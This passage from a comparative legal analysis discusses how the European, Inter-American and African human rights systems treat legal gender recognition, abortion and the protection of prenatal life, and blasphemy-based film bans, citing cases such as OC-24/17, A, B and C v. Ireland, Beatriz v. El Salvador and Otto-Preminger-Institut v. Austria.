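| Divorce | Not allowed, by implication | Allowed in 2014, where the couple could keep a near-equal partnership |
| Minimum age | No automatic bar | No clear ruling |
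| Choice of male or female only | Not settled | Allowed in 2023 for an intersex applicant |

### OC-24/17 on gender identity

When Costa Rica asked for OC-24/17, its Civil Code let people change their name only with a judge's permission. Objectors had fifteen days to come forward, and the judge had to obtain the applicant's police record.

No article of the American Convention mentions gender identity. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights derived a right to recognition from the rights to a name, to privacy, to personal liberty and to juridical personality, which means recognition as a holder of legal rights. In paragraph 160 it set five requirements for the procedure:

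- It must cover the whole record, including the name, the photograph and the sex or gender marker.
- The applicant's free and informed consent must be its only basis, without medical or psychological certificates "that could be unreasonable or pathologizing".
- It must be confidential, and the new document must not reveal the change.
- It must be prompt and, as far as possible, free of charge.
- Officials may not ask for proof of surgery or hormone therapy.

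The rest of the opinion leaves little room for certificates, though the wording of the second requirement could suggest that some remain acceptable. The Court objects that medical certificates treat being trans as a pathology (para. 130), and says that an official may refuse an application only because of a defect in the applicant's consent (para. 160). States may use a court instead of a registry office, but the judge could check only for such a defect. The Court considers an administrative or notarial procedure the most suitable.

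The Court argues partly from equality, since cisgender people, whose gender identity matches the sex recorded at birth, never have to prove their gender identity (para. 131). The comparison is inexact because they are not asking the state to alter a record. The Court's other reasons for not requiring proof are more persuasive. A change of marker leaves a person's earlier legal obligations intact (para. 120), and the state, not the applicant, is responsible for keeping its files consistent (para. 132). These points answer the worry about people escaping debts or prosecution, but not concerns about settings such as prisons, where the marker itself may determine how the state treats someone.

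All seven judges supported these conclusions, including Vio Grossi, who dissented on marriage. The conclusions also have firmer legal backing than the one on marriage, because the Court has since applied them in a contentious judgment. Vicky Hernández, a trans woman and activist, was shot dead in San Pedro Sula in June 2009, during a curfew that followed the coup in Honduras. In *Vicky Hernández v. Honduras* (2021), the Court held the state responsible for her death and found that the authorities had disregarded her gender identity. Its order, which binds only Honduras, requires the state to create a recognition procedure that follows OC-24/17.

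### Surgery and sterilisation

The European duty to recognise a change of legal gender dates from *Christine Goodwin v. the United Kingdom* (2002). Goodwin had undergone surgery, but British law still treated her as a man for purposes including marriage and the pension age. The European Court had rejected similar claims in 1986, 1990 and 1998, but it ruled unanimously for Goodwin, giving more weight to an international trend towards recognition than to the lack of a common European approach. Judge Lobov later complained in *Fedotova* that the majority had replaced consensus with a trend, but the Court had already used that method in *Goodwin* twenty years earlier.

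Goodwin's victory did not help people who had not had surgery. In *A.P., Garçon and Nicot v. France* (2017), the Court held that a state may not require applicants to undergo unwanted sterilisation, or unwanted treatment very likely to cause it, before legally recognising their gender. Such a rule forces people to give up their physical integrity to exercise their right to private life.

The Czech Republic kept such a rule for another eight years. T.H., who is non-binary, took hormones but refused irreversible surgery for fear of complications. The Czech authorities therefore would not change T.H.'s birth number, a personal code that reveals the holder's sex because officials add 50 to the month of birth for women. In 2021 the Czech Constitutional Court came within one vote of annulling a provision in T.H.'s case. It annulled the surgery requirement in 2024, with effect from 30 June 2025.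 Eighteen days before that date, the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation of Article 8 in *Case of T.H. v. the Czech Republic* (2025), which the government had already conceded. T.H. received €2,000 for legal costs and no damages.

Both regional courts therefore reject compulsory sterilisation. In May 2018 the European Committee of Social Rights, which monitors a separate European treaty, cited OC-24/17 when it condemned the Czech rule, according to ESCR-Net's *Advisory Opinion on Gender Identity, Equality, and Non-Discrimination of Same-Sex Couples*. The courts agree less fully on other treatment. OC-24/17 also rules out requiring hormone therapy, whereas the Strasbourg judgments have concentrated on procedures that may leave people infertile.

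### Diagnosis and medical examination

The applicants in the French case lost on two points. The European Court accepted that France could require a psychiatric diagnosis of gender identity disorder, and that a French court could order a medical examination of A.P., who had already had surgery abroad and did not want experts to check it. Seven months later, the Inter-American Court rejected requiring medical certificates. Its opinion, OC-24/17, cites the French judgment on sterilisation, but its passage on certificates does not mention that the European judges had just allowed them.

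The European position may be weakening. In 2017 the World Health Organization still classified "transsexualism" as a mental disorder, but its current classification uses the term "gender incongruence" and places it in a chapter on sexual health. The Court noted this change in *T.H.* but did not withdraw its earlier ruling, probably because nobody had asked it to. It also repeated that states may use stringent procedures to verify why someone wants to change their legal identity. A government could therefore drop the psychiatric diagnosis but still require some expert assessment. The Czech Constitutional Court had suggested opinions from several independent sexologists and a period of reflection. Under OC-24/17, states could not impose such requirements on adults.

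The Court has little reason to go further soon, because there is no European consensus. In March 2024 the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights counted 11 member states that let people change their gender marker by self-determination, usually with a simple declaration. At least as many still required sterilisation or other invasive procedures.

### Divorce

Some states require married applicants to divorce because recognition would otherwise create a same-sex marriage. In *Hämäläinen v. Finland* (2014), a trans woman wanted to change her legal gender to female and stay married to her wife. Finland allowed the change only if the couple divorced or, with the wife's consent, converted their marriage into a registered partnership. The Grand Chamber found no violation, by fourteen votes to three, because the partnership offered nearly the same protection as marriage and there was no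 European consensus on same-sex marriage.

That reasoning does not work in a country without partnerships. On 8 September 2026 Turkey's Constitutional Court unanimously upheld a rule that applicants must be unmarried and at least 18, according to Bianet's *Turkey’s top court unanimously refuses to annul law provision allowing gender reassignment* (2026). A local court had challenged the conditions as too lenient. Turkey does not recognise same-sex couples, so a married applicant must give up every legal tie to her spouse. ILGA-Europe's *Annual Review 2026 Legal Gender Recognition* (2026) reports that in Bosnia and Herzegovina, a Sarajevo court ruled in 2025 for a trans woman who had refused to divorce her wife, but officials still would not let her proceed. Because *Fedotova* requires some legal recognition for same-sex couples, either woman would have a good case in Strasbourg.

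OC-24/17 implies that states may not require divorce before recognising a person's gender, although its five requirements do not mention divorce. The Inter-American Court endorses the view of United Nations bodies that states should not ask for proof of unmarried status (para. 129), and a procedure that depends solely on consent cannot include such a condition. The Court also says that recognition leaves existing family rights and duties unchanged. A state that opened marriage to same-sex couples, as OC-24/17 also demands, would have no reason to require divorce.

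### Minimum age and Ecuador's ruling

OC-24/17 applies the right to recognition to children, but states must consider the child's best interests, growing autonomy and own views, and any restriction must be proportionate (para. 154). The Court praises Argentina's law, under which parents or guardians apply with the child's express agreement and a children's lawyer assists. If the parents or guardians refuse, a judge decides.

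Ecuador's Constitutional Court considered a stricter statute in Judgment 4-24-CN/26, which became public on 10 March 2026. The parents of a 15-year-old boy had asked the civil registry to change his gender marker. The registry refused because the law requires applicants to be adults. Human Rights Watch's *Ecuador* (2026) reports that the judges found it unconstitutional to apply the age limit automatically in such a case. The boy had his guardians' support, and psychosocial evaluations showed that he was mature enough to make a free and informed decision. The court said that age could not be the "determining and sole criterion".

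The judges left the statute in force and kept several safeguards. The authorities can assess each adolescent individually, provide psychosocial support and involve the family, and they must listen to the young person. The ruling leaves unclear what should happen when parents object, because the parents in this case had made the request themselves.

Human Rights Watch also notes that international standards increasingly treat compulsory psychological evaluation as a violation of privacy and autonomy. OC-24/17 takes that view for adults, but its emphasis on a child's growing autonomy implies that somebody may need to judge the child's maturity. Ecuador's approach therefore seems compatible with the opinion, provided the evaluation assesses the adolescent's ability to decide and not whether he is really a boy. The Ecuadorian judgment is a national one, so it binds only authorities in Ecuador.

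### A third marker

In *Y v. France* (2023), an intersex person, born with sex characteristics that did not fit the usual definitions of male or female, wanted a "neutral" or "intersex" entry on their birth certificate. The European Court found no violation, by six votes to one. Few European states offered such an entry, and the Court left France to decide whether and when to introduce one.

*T.H.* could have raised the same question for non-binary people. T.H. first asked for a neutral marker or, failing that, a female one, but later told the Czech courts that the request was for a female marker, since Czech law had no third option. T.H. did not explicitly challenge the lack of a third option in Strasbourg. The judges therefore treated the case as a request to change from male to female. Verfassungsblog's *A Door Opened, But Not Fully* (2025) criticises them for recasting a non-binary person's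 claim in binary terms, and Chollet (2025), in *A (binary) right to self-determination*, calls the outcome a drawback for non-binary people.

PILA's *ECtHR Reaffirms Ban on Forced Sterilisation but Fails to Recognise Non-Binary Identities* (2025) goes too far when it describes the judgment as refusing to recognise a duty to provide neutral gender markers. The Court said in paragraph 47 that the case did not concern any such duty. Still, the judges spoke approvingly of respecting Czech society's binary view of gender, which does not encourage another attempt to obtain neutral markers through the Court.

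The Inter-American Court has not decided whether states must offer a third gender marker either. In paragraph 115 of OC-24/17, it says that states must recognise people with "diverse gender identities" as such. A non-binary applicant could base a strong argument on that sentence, but the opinion does not expressly require a third marker.

### The EU Court and Bulgaria

The Court of Justice of the European Union has decided gender recognition cases under free movement law, as it did with same-sex marriage. In *Mirin* (2024) it required Romania to accept a change of name and gender that a Romanian citizen had obtained in Britain. The applicant in *Shipova*, a Bulgarian trans woman living in Italy, had no foreign document for Bulgaria to accept. In 2017 she asked the Bulgarian authorities to correct her birth record. They refused, and Bulgaria's highest courts later held that "sex" in Bulgarian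 law could mean only biological sex.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-43/24* (2026), announced on 12 March, that Bulgaria must let a woman whose identity card describes her as male change her records. The mismatch hinders her free movement because she has to dispel doubts whenever she travels or meets officials. EAPIL's *CJEU* (2026) explains that the judges did not accept moral or religious considerations as a justification. They added that a Bulgarian court must disregard its own constitutional court's interpretation where it prevents such a change.

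Ertuna Lagrand (2026), in *Building on Strasbourg*, shows that the judges relied heavily on Strasbourg's case law, including the rule against unwanted surgery. She also cites the legal scholar Uladzislau Belavusau, who warned that the cross-border element was weak. Genovese (2026), in *From recognition to positive obligations*, objects that the judgment never explains whether states must change a person's sex or their gender. The conceptual criticism is fair, but it should matter less in practice because the ruling lists sex, names and the personal identification number among the data that Bulgaria must allow people to amend.

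The judgment covers only citizens who have exercised their right to move to or live in another member state. Watermark Out News' *Top Bulgarian court rules government must legally recognize trans people* (2026) omits this limit from its summary. It reports that on 22 July Bulgaria's Supreme Court of Cassation applied the judgment in favour of four trans applicants, including the woman from *Shipova*. Bulgaria still has no statutory procedure for changing legal gender.

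Strasbourg ruled against Bulgaria on gender recognition in 2020, yet three years later the country's Supreme Court closed off recognition. EU law succeeded partly because national judges must set aside domestic rules that conflict with it. Hungary banned recognition in 2020 and had not carried out the reforms required by an earlier Strasbourg judgment, so lawyers there also turned to EU law, using its data protection rules, as they explain in European Law Blog's *An unorthodox use of the GDPR*. In *Deldits* (2025), the Luxembourg court held that an Iranian trans man with refugee status could have inaccurate gender data corrected without proof of surgery. His claim did not depend on free movement between member states.

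### The nearest African material

Neither the African Court nor the African Commission appears to have ruled on legal gender recognition. Resolution 275 does not cover identity documents. In a 2013 resolution, the Commission condemned involuntary sterilisation, mainly of women living with HIV, and in a 2023 resolution it asked states to protect intersex people from non-consensual surgery. Both resolutions would help an applicant challenge a surgery requirement, though neither is binding.

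Article 5 of the African Charter guarantees dignity and recognition of a person's legal status. The Inter-American Court relied partly on an equivalent right, so African judges could use Article 5 to support a right to change one's legal gender. The two-sex rule in the draft family charter counts against such a right.

Some African states let people change their legal gender under national law. In 2017 Botswana's High Court ordered officials to change a trans man's gender marker. The court applied Botswana's constitution, so its ruling is not evidence of a regional rule.

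### One applicant in three systems

Suppose a 30-year-old woman wants to change the male marker on her documents. She takes hormones but has not had surgery, refuses to see a psychiatrist and is married to a woman.

When a married trans woman in Honduras applies to change her legal gender, officials should ask only whether she consents. If they demanded a diagnosis or a divorce, she could cite *Vicky Hernández*, which binds the state directly. The registry might argue that the constitutional ban on same-sex marriage prevents her from staying married after the change. She could then cite OC-24/17, under which recognition must not alter her existing family rights.

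Under its current law, Turkey would refuse her application because she is married and has no medical report, and it would also require surgery. The European Court would probably find against Turkey on the surgery and divorce requirements. She could still lose on the diagnosis requirement unless the court abandoned its 2017 ruling. A Bulgarian in her position who had moved to Italy could also rely on *Shipova*, but the applicant in that case had medical opinions confirming her gender identity, so the case does not settle whether a state may ask for them.

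A Malawian applicant could eventually take her case to the African Court. Her lawyers could cite the European and Inter-American courts, but the African judges would have to decide every condition for changing legal gender for the first time. A Kenyan applicant would have to go to the African Commission instead.

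## Abortion and the protection of prenatal life

The regional treaties differ more on abortion than on same-sex couples or gender recognition. Article 2 of the European Convention protects "everyone's right to life" but does not specify when life begins. Article 4(1) of the American Convention requires the law to protect life "in general, from the moment of conception". In Africa, Article 14(2)(c) of the Maputo Protocol requires states to authorise medical abortion after sexual assault, rape or incest, and when a pregnancy endangers the woman's mental or physical health or the life of the woman or the foetus. No other human rights treaty expressly requires states to allow abortion.

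The systems differ less in their case law on abortion than in their treaty texts. Neither the European nor the Inter-American Court has recognised a right to abortion, and both have ruled against governments mainly for leaving women and doctors unsure of what the law allowed. The African treaty provision is the most specific, but the African Court has yet to apply it.

### From Vo v. France to A, B and C v. Ireland

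In *Vo v. France* (2004), a doctor in Lyon confused two patients with the same surname and pierced the amniotic sac of a woman in her sixth month of pregnancy, who lost the child she wanted. The French courts would not convict him of unintentional homicide because French criminal law did not treat a foetus as a person. The European Court declined to decide whether the unborn are persons under Article 2 and left the matter to each state, since Europe had no agreed scientific or legal definition of when life begins. It added that even if Article 2 did apply, the chance to sue for damages was enough protection.

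The European Court of Human Rights relied on *Vo*, which was not about abortion, to decide its main abortion case, *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010). Irish voters had added a clause protecting the unborn to their Constitution in 1983, and Irish law allowed abortion only if the woman's life was at risk, including from suicide. The three applicants had travelled to Britain for abortions. A sought an abortion for her health and well-being, and B for her well-being alone. C, who had had cancer, feared for her life but said she could not establish whether she qualified for an abortion in Ireland.

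For A and B, the Court started from a wide margin of appreciation, because abortion raises acute moral questions. It then asked whether the laws of other states narrowed that margin, as they later did for same-sex couples in *Fedotova*. It found a consensus for allowing abortion on broader grounds than Ireland did. A could have had a lawful abortion on health and well-being grounds in about 40 of the 47 member states, and B on well-being grounds in about 35. About 30 states would have allowed either of them an abortion on request. Only three states were stricter than Ireland.

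The Court nevertheless held that this consensus was not decisive. In *Vo*, it had let each state decide whether to treat the unborn as persons. It reasoned that the rights of the foetus and the woman are inseparable, so a state free to decide how far to protect the foetus must also have some freedom in weighing that protection against the woman's rights. The Court also gave weight to the fact that Irish women could lawfully travel abroad for an abortion. It ruled against A and B by eleven votes to six.

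Strasbourg Observers (2010), an academic blog, found the treatment of consensus the most surprising part of the judgment. The six dissenters argued that even a state that regards the foetus as a person has to weigh its life against the woman's health, and that most European laws agreed on that question. They also objected that the Court had never before let a nation's "profound moral views" override a European consensus. Judge Mary Finlay Geoghegan, who sat for Ireland, defended the result on a different ground, arguing that abortion laws show what a state permits, but not that it has weighed a public interest in unborn life like Ireland's. The distinction is real, but the Court seldom asks why states passed the laws it counts, and it could rarely find a consensus if it did.

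The majority was also not fully united. Two of its eleven judges, López Guerra and Casadevall, wrote that the ruling should cover only A and B, and that a ban might violate Article 8 where the danger to a woman's health was grave. Counting the six dissenters, eight of the seventeen judges either rejected Ireland's ban or were prepared to reject it if the danger to health were grave.

The Court ruled unanimously for C and awarded her €15,000. PILA's *ECtHR rules Ireland's failure to implement constitutional right to abortion* (2010) explains that Ireland had not properly implemented the right to abortion that its Constitution gave women whose lives were in danger. Ireland passed a statute on such cases in 2013. The Court had not required Ireland to allow abortion for women like A and B, and Ireland did so only after voters repealed the constitutional clause in 2018.

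### The Polish cases

Most of the European Court's other abortion judgments concern Poland, and they resemble C's case. A state may decide when to permit abortion, but where it does, women must have a real possibility of obtaining one.

| Judgment | What happened | Why the Court found a violation |
|---|---|---|
| *Tysiąc* (2007) | Doctors refused an abortion to a woman who feared that pregnancy would damage her sight | She had no timely way to challenge their refusal |
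| *R.R.* (2011) | Doctors delayed genetic tests until the legal time limit had passed | She could not find out whether she qualified, and the doctors humiliated her |
| *P. and S.* (2012) | Hospitals obstructed a 14-year-old who was pregnant after a rape | The authorities blocked a lawful abortion, disclosed her data and detained her |
| *M.L.* (2023) | A hospital cancelled an abortion after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal removed foetal abnormality as a lawful ground | The Tribunal's panel included judges whose appointment was irregular |
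| *A.R.* (2025) | The government took three months to publish the same Tribunal ruling | A pregnant woman could not tell what the law was |

M.L.'s foetus had Down's syndrome, and she travelled to the Netherlands for an abortion. She won because the European Court objected to the composition of the Tribunal that had imposed Poland's restriction. The Court did not decide whether Poland may ban abortion for foetal abnormality. If parliament passed the same restriction by ordinary statute, neither *M.L.* nor *A.R.* would be much help to a woman who challenged it. Earlier in 2023, the Court had dismissed complaints from several women who feared the effects of the restriction but could not show that it had affected them directly.

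### "In general, from the moment of conception"

The Inter-American Commission considered the phrase "in general" in its 1981 decision on "Baby Boy", a complaint by American anti-abortion campaigners about an abortion in Boston. Since the complaint was against the United States, the Commission applied the American Declaration rather than the Convention. It rejected the complaint, noting that the drafters of the Declaration had dropped an early reference to conception. It added that the drafters of the Convention had inserted "in general" because several American states already allowed some abortions. The point about the Convention is good historical evidence, but the Commission did not need it to decide the case.

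The Inter-American Court gave its own interpretation in *Artavia Murillo v. Costa Rica* (2012). Costa Rica's Constitutional Chamber had banned in vitro fertilisation because the procedure destroys embryos. The Court ruled against the ban on three grounds:

- "Conception" means the implantation of the embryo in the uterus, not fertilisation.
- An embryo is not a "person" under Article 4(1).
- "In general" means that the protection of prenatal life is not absolute and increases gradually as the pregnancy develops.

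Judge Vio Grossi dissented, as he later did on same-sex marriage. He argued that when states adopted the Convention in 1969, "conception" meant fertilisation. He is probably right about ordinary usage, though before in vitro fertilisation treaty drafters had little reason to distinguish fertilisation from implantation. The dispute matters less for abortion, which ends a pregnancy after implantation. The abortion question depends instead on the Court's reading of "in general", which the drafting history supports.

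The reading has spread beyond Costa Rica. *Beatriz v. El Salvador* (2025), a commentary from the anti-abortion group Americans United for Life, notes that many national courts adopted the idea of gradual protection and that supporters of bills to decriminalise abortion in Chile and Argentina relied on it.

### Manuela and Beatriz

El Salvador's Penal Code punishes abortion without listing any exceptions. The Inter-American Court has heard two cases against the country but did not rule on the ban in either.

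In 2008, Manuela, a poor, illiterate woman from rural El Salvador, went to hospital with an obstetric emergency. Staff reported her to the authorities, a court sentenced her to 30 years for aggravated homicide, and she died of cancer in custody. In *Manuela v. El Salvador* (2021), the Inter-American Court held that Salvadoran law was unclear about whether doctors had to keep a patient's confidence or report her. It ruled that confidentiality must take priority over reporting in an obstetric emergency. The judgment protects women who seek treatment but does not address whether the state may ban abortion.

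The second case, the Corte Interamericana de Derechos Humanos' *Caso Beatriz y otros Vs. El Salvador* (2024), raised that question directly. It concerned a young woman with lupus, kidney disease and rheumatoid arthritis who became pregnant for the second time. The foetus had anencephaly, a failure of the brain and skull to develop, and could not survive outside the womb. On 12 April 2013, a committee of 15 specialists advised ending the pregnancy before the twentieth week, when the risk to her was lowest. The hospital feared prosecution, so it asked several authorities what it could do and received conflicting answers.

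Beatriz also applied to El Salvador's Constitutional Chamber. After 48 days it replied that neither the mother's rights nor those of the unborn took priority, that it could not authorise an abortion, and that her doctors must choose the treatment and bear the risks. She had a caesarean on 3 June, and her daughter died within hours. Beatriz had spent about 81 days in hospital, away from her one-year-old son.

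The Inter-American Court found that El Salvador had violated Beatriz's rights to personal integrity, private life, health and judicial protection. It also found that the delays amounted to obstetric violence, meaning abusive or negligent treatment of women during pregnancy and childbirth. The Court attributed these failings to the lack of medical protocols and the resulting legal uncertainty. The headline of its press release, *El Salvador es responsable por violencia obstétrica* (Corte Interamericana de Derechos Humanos, 2024), does not mention abortion. The Court found no violation of the right to life, because the evidence did not link Beatriz's death in 2017 to her treatment in 2013.

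The remedy was just as limited. The Inter-American Commission had asked for a law allowing abortion if the foetus could not survive, the woman's life was at risk or her health was at serious risk. The Court instead gave El Salvador a year to issue guidelines for doctors and judges on pregnancies that endanger a woman's life and health, and said amending the existing protocols would be enough.

While the Penal Code stays as it is, it may limit what those guidelines can permit. El Salvador had told the Court that general defences in criminal law already allow doctors to end a pregnancy when that is necessary to save the woman's life, and the guidelines could build on this. It is much less clear that they could authorise an abortion to prevent serious but survivable harm such as kidney failure. The Court also reminded Salvadoran judges of their duty of conventionality control. But because it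 never said whether the ban is compatible with the Convention, a judge who wants to test the ban has no direct ruling to apply.

Judge Humberto Sierra Porto thought the Court had evaded the case. In *Concurring and Partially Dissenting Opinion of Judge Humberto Antonio Sierra Porto* (2024), he argued that the criminal ban had itself violated Beatriz's rights, including her right to life and her reproductive autonomy, and that El Salvador should have to change its legislation. He called the judgment a harmful precedent. Opponents of abortion were pleased that the Court had not ruled against the ban. Polo, writing for the Political Network for Values, calls the judgment historic and says it strengthens the defence of life from conception.

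Both reactions overstate what the Court decided. It ruled against El Salvador, but it neither created a right to abortion nor approved the ban. Sierra Porto's criticism of the reasoning is still convincing. The doctors hesitated because they could go to prison, not simply because they lacked a protocol, and the judgment records their fear of criminal liability.

*Beatriz* cites *Tysiąc* on the importance of timely decisions, and the European and Inter-American Courts set similar minimum requirements, though the Inter-American Court requires somewhat more. Ireland and Poland lost in the European Court because they failed to make abortion accessible on grounds that their own laws recognised. The Inter-American Court required El Salvador to provide clear guidance even though its abortion law recognised no grounds at all.

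### The case for protecting prenatal life

Defenders of prenatal protection start from the premise that a person must be alive to have any other right. In *A, B and C*, the European Centre for Law and Justice and two other anti-abortion groups argued on this basis that the right to life of the unborn outweighs a woman's rights to privacy and bodily integrity. They added that Ireland's law treated mother and child as equals, since it allowed abortion when the mother's life was at risk.

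The dissenting judges replied that the two sets of rights are inherently unequal, because the woman already takes part in social life and the foetus does not. This argument is weak because it would also seem to give a newborn less protection than an adult. A better reply is that the right to life does not usually entitle one person to use another's body. No state compels a parent to donate a kidney to a dying child, for example. Defenders of abortion restrictions answer that abortion ends a life deliberately, whereas a parent who refuses to donate merely fails to save one. The disagreement is then about how far the state can require a woman to sustain another life, a question that does not depend on when life begins.

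In *Beatriz*, El Salvador's lawyers argued that no treaty binding the country provides a right to abortion and that the international texts calling for decriminalisation are not binding. A court that recognised such a right, they said, would impose an obligation that states never accepted. They also cited *Artavia Murillo*, which they read as requiring the law to protect prenatal life as a general rule, with exceptions only when rights conflict. That is a fair reading of "in general", so the judgment does not support only one side. But Beatriz did not need a specific right to abortion, because she could rely on her rights to health, private life and personal integrity, which El Salvador had accepted. The European Court likewise held that Article 8 confers no right to abortion but that Ireland's ban interfered with private life and therefore required justification.

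The lawyers also argued that a ban protects unborn girls and severely disabled children from discrimination. The Commission answered that the ban could not achieve this in Beatriz's case, because no law could have saved her daughter. That answer applies to anencephaly but not to Down's syndrome, so in a case like *M.L.* one would have to argue that a state can oppose prejudice against disabled people without making a woman continue a pregnancy.

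Ireland also disagreed with Doctors for Choice and a British abortion provider about whether bans work. Ireland pointed out that the number of women travelling to Britain for abortions had fallen from 6,673 in 2001 to 4,686 in 2007, and that few Irish women died in childbirth. The two organisations attributed the fall to travel elsewhere and to abortion pills. The figures cannot settle the matter because they include only women who gave an Irish address at a British clinic. A defender of the ban could also argue that a law against killing is worth having even if many people break it.

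The pro homine principle cannot resolve the conflict, because each side claims it for a different person.

### The Maputo Protocol and its reservations

In 2014 the African Commission explained Article 14 of the Protocol in its General Comment No. 2. It asked states to remove obstacles such as requiring several doctors to approve an abortion or a husband or parent to consent to it. It also said that states should not prosecute women for using services to which the Protocol entitles them. The duty to authorise abortion on the listed grounds has more force than these recommendations because it is in the Protocol itself.

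A state can avoid that duty by making a reservation, which lets it join a treaty without accepting a particular provision. Kenya, Uganda and Rwanda all made reservations to Article 14(2)(c), though Rwanda withdrew its own in 2012. In 2026, at the opening of the African Commission's 87th session in Banjul, The Gambia announced that it was withdrawing all its reservations to the Protocol. These dated from 2006 and covered marriage, divorce, inheritance and reproductive health, according to Touray, in *Banjul Summit confronts widening abuses across Africa*. The withdrawal binds The Gambia to all of Article 14, but Gambian doctors will still need domestic law that lets them act on it.

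A case in Kenya shows the gap between the Protocol and national practice. In September 2019, police in Kilifi arrested a 16-year-old girl in her hospital bed. They also arrested Salim Mohammed, the clinician who had treated her for complications from an abortion. The girl spent more than a month in a juvenile prison because she could not afford bail. Kenya's High Court quashed the charges in 2022 and declared access to abortion a constitutional right. On 24 April 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed that judgment. Africanews quotes the judges as saying that abortion "is not a fundamental right guaranteed under the Constitution", which prohibits it with limited exceptions. The Centre for Reproductive Rights said it would appeal to the Supreme Court.

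The Standard's *Appellate court ruling and draft African Charter pose threat on abortion rights* reports that the Court of Appeal allowed an exception only for risk to the mother's life. Kenya's Constitution also permits abortion when her health is in danger, and the passages Africanews quotes do not remove that ground. The ruling's more immediate effect is to let investigators question afterwards whether a patient's health really was at risk. Fear of such investigations is the kind of fear that states should remove under General Comment No. 2. Kenya's reservation makes it hard to call the ruling a breach of Article 14(2)(c), though the girl's treatment raises separate questions about dignity and liberty under the African Charter.

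### A pregnancy from rape

Suppose that a healthy adult woman is pregnant after a rape and wants an abortion.

In Poland, a pregnant rape victim would qualify for an abortion if a prosecutor confirmed that the pregnancy probably resulted from a crime. If hospitals then obstructed her, she could rely on *P. and S.*, in which a 14-year-old had the prosecutor's certificate but still had to travel about 500 kilometres for an abortion. In Malta, where the law makes no exception for rape, she would have to persuade the European Court that the ban itself violated her right to private life or subjected her to inhuman treatment. *A, B and C* would weaken her case but not decide it, because none of the three women had become pregnant through rape.

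In El Salvador, the previous Penal Code exempted abortion after rape from punishment, but the present one does not. The guidelines ordered in *Beatriz* concern risks to life and health, so they would help someone pregnant from rape only if doctors counted serious psychological harm as a health risk. The nearest regional precedent is a settlement that the Inter-American Commission approved in 2007, after Mexican officials had dissuaded a 13-year-old rape victim, Paulina Ramírez, from having a lawful abortion. Lawyers in a Salvadoran case could also cite the UN Human Rights Committee's January 2025 findings against Ecuador and Nicaragua for making girls continue pregnancies that resulted from rape, but those findings do not bind the Inter-American Court.

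A Gambian woman pregnant from rape would have the clearest claim to an abortion once the withdrawal of her country's reservations takes effect. The Standard's opinion article on the draft family charter notes that rape is one of the grounds for abortion in the Maputo Protocol. If the Gambian authorities refused her, she could sue in the African Court after exhausting domestic remedies, because The Gambia accepts individual cases. Her pregnancy would be over long before then, so a judgment could only compensate her and change the law for others.

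Kenya's reservation would prevent her from relying on the Protocol's rape ground. Under the Constitution, she would need a health professional to certify a danger to her life or health. The High Court accepted in 2019 that a pregnancy from rape can meet that test, but after the April ruling her doctor would have more reason to fear an investigation.

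## Blasphemy and insult to religion

Authorities in Austria and Chile each kept a film from adult audiences because it offended Catholics. Austria won its case before the European Court in 1994, and Chile lost before the Inter-American Court in 2001. Both rulings are judgments in contentious cases with similar facts, so they are easier to compare than the two systems' rulings on marriage.

### The two films

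The Otto-Preminger-Institut, an association that ran a cinema in Innsbruck, announced six showings of *Das Liebeskonzil* ("Council in Heaven") for May 1985. The film portrays God as a senile old man who bows down to the Devil, Christ as feeble-minded and the Virgin Mary as lustful. The three ask the Devil to punish human immorality, and he devises syphilis. Viewers had to buy a ticket and be at least 17. At the request of the Catholic diocese, the public prosecutor brought a charge of disparaging religious doctrines, and a court ordered the film's seizure the day before the first showing. A forfeiture order in 1986 made it impossible to show the film anywhere in Austria.

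In *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights found, by six votes to three, no violation of Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. The Court accepted that Austria was protecting a right of citizens "not to be insulted in their religious feelings", and linked this to freedom of religion under Article 9. It said that speakers should, as far as possible, avoid expressions that are "gratuitously offensive" and contribute nothing to public debate. Because Europeans had no uniform view of religion's place in society, the Court allowed national authorities a margin of appreciation. It also gave weight to Tyrol's Catholic majority (87% of the population, according to the government).

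The majority counted the cinema's advertising against it, because the publicity made the showings public enough to offend people who never attended. The three dissenters saw the same advertising as a warning that let sensitive people stay away. The dissenters have the stronger argument, because the majority's reasoning implies that a cinema causes more offence the more clearly it tells people what a film contains.

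Chile's film council banned Martin Scorsese's *The Last Temptation of Christ* in 1988 but approved it for adults in 1996. Seven citizens challenged the approval "for and in the name of Jesus Christ, the Catholic Church and themselves". The Santiago Court of Appeal ruled for them in January 1997, reasoning that the film deformed the image of Christ and that pluralism does not mean denigrating other people's beliefs. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling.

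In *Olmedo Bustos v. Chile* (2001), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation of freedom of thought and expression under Article 13. The victims were six people who had wanted the film shown, rather than its distributor, because Article 13 also protects the right to receive ideas. Chile's government hardly defended the ban. The president had already proposed abolishing film censorship, and the government argued mainly that a court's decision does not make the whole state responsible unless the executive accepts it. The judges replied that any organ of the state can violate the Convention, and ordered Chile to change its law. Chile amended its constitution later that year.

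### How much the treaty text explains

Article 10(2) of the European Convention allows restrictions on expression that are "necessary in a democratic society" for aims such as preventing disorder or protecting the rights of others. It sets the same test for banning a work in advance and punishing its publisher afterwards, although the European Court examines advance bans with particular care.

The American Convention does make that distinction. Article 13(2) prohibits prior censorship and allows only "subsequent imposition of liability", under a law necessary to protect other people's rights or reputation, national security, public order, health or morals. The one exception, in Article 13(4), allows a state to censor public entertainment in advance, but only to control children's and adolescents' access to it.

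This is why Chile lost. The film council had already excluded minors, so stopping adults from seeing the film was prior censorship, whatever the reason for it. The Inter-American Court did not have to weigh the feelings of Chilean Catholics, and did not. Austria would have lost under the same text, because the Innsbruck cinema also excluded minors.

Article 10(2) permits proportionate restrictions but leaves judges to decide which ones are proportionate, so its text alone does not explain why Austria won. The European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time examined complaints before the Court did, applied the same article to the same facts and voted nine to five against the seizure and thirteen to one against the forfeiture. The Court reached the opposite result because it read Article 9 as protecting religious feelings and deferred to the Austrian authorities on what people in Tyrol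 would find intolerable.

The Chilean judgment does not show how the Inter-American Court would judge either step. If Chile had let the film open and then fined the distributor, the judges would have had to decide whether the fine was necessary to protect other people's rights or public morals. The two systems conflict over banning a work in advance, but the Inter-American Court does not appear to have ruled on punishing religious insult after a work is released.

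### The European cases after Otto-Preminger

| Case | Words or images | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wingrove v. the United Kingdom* (1996) | A short film of Saint Teresa of Ávila's erotic visions of the crucified Christ | Refusal of a certificate for video distribution | No violation, 7–2 |
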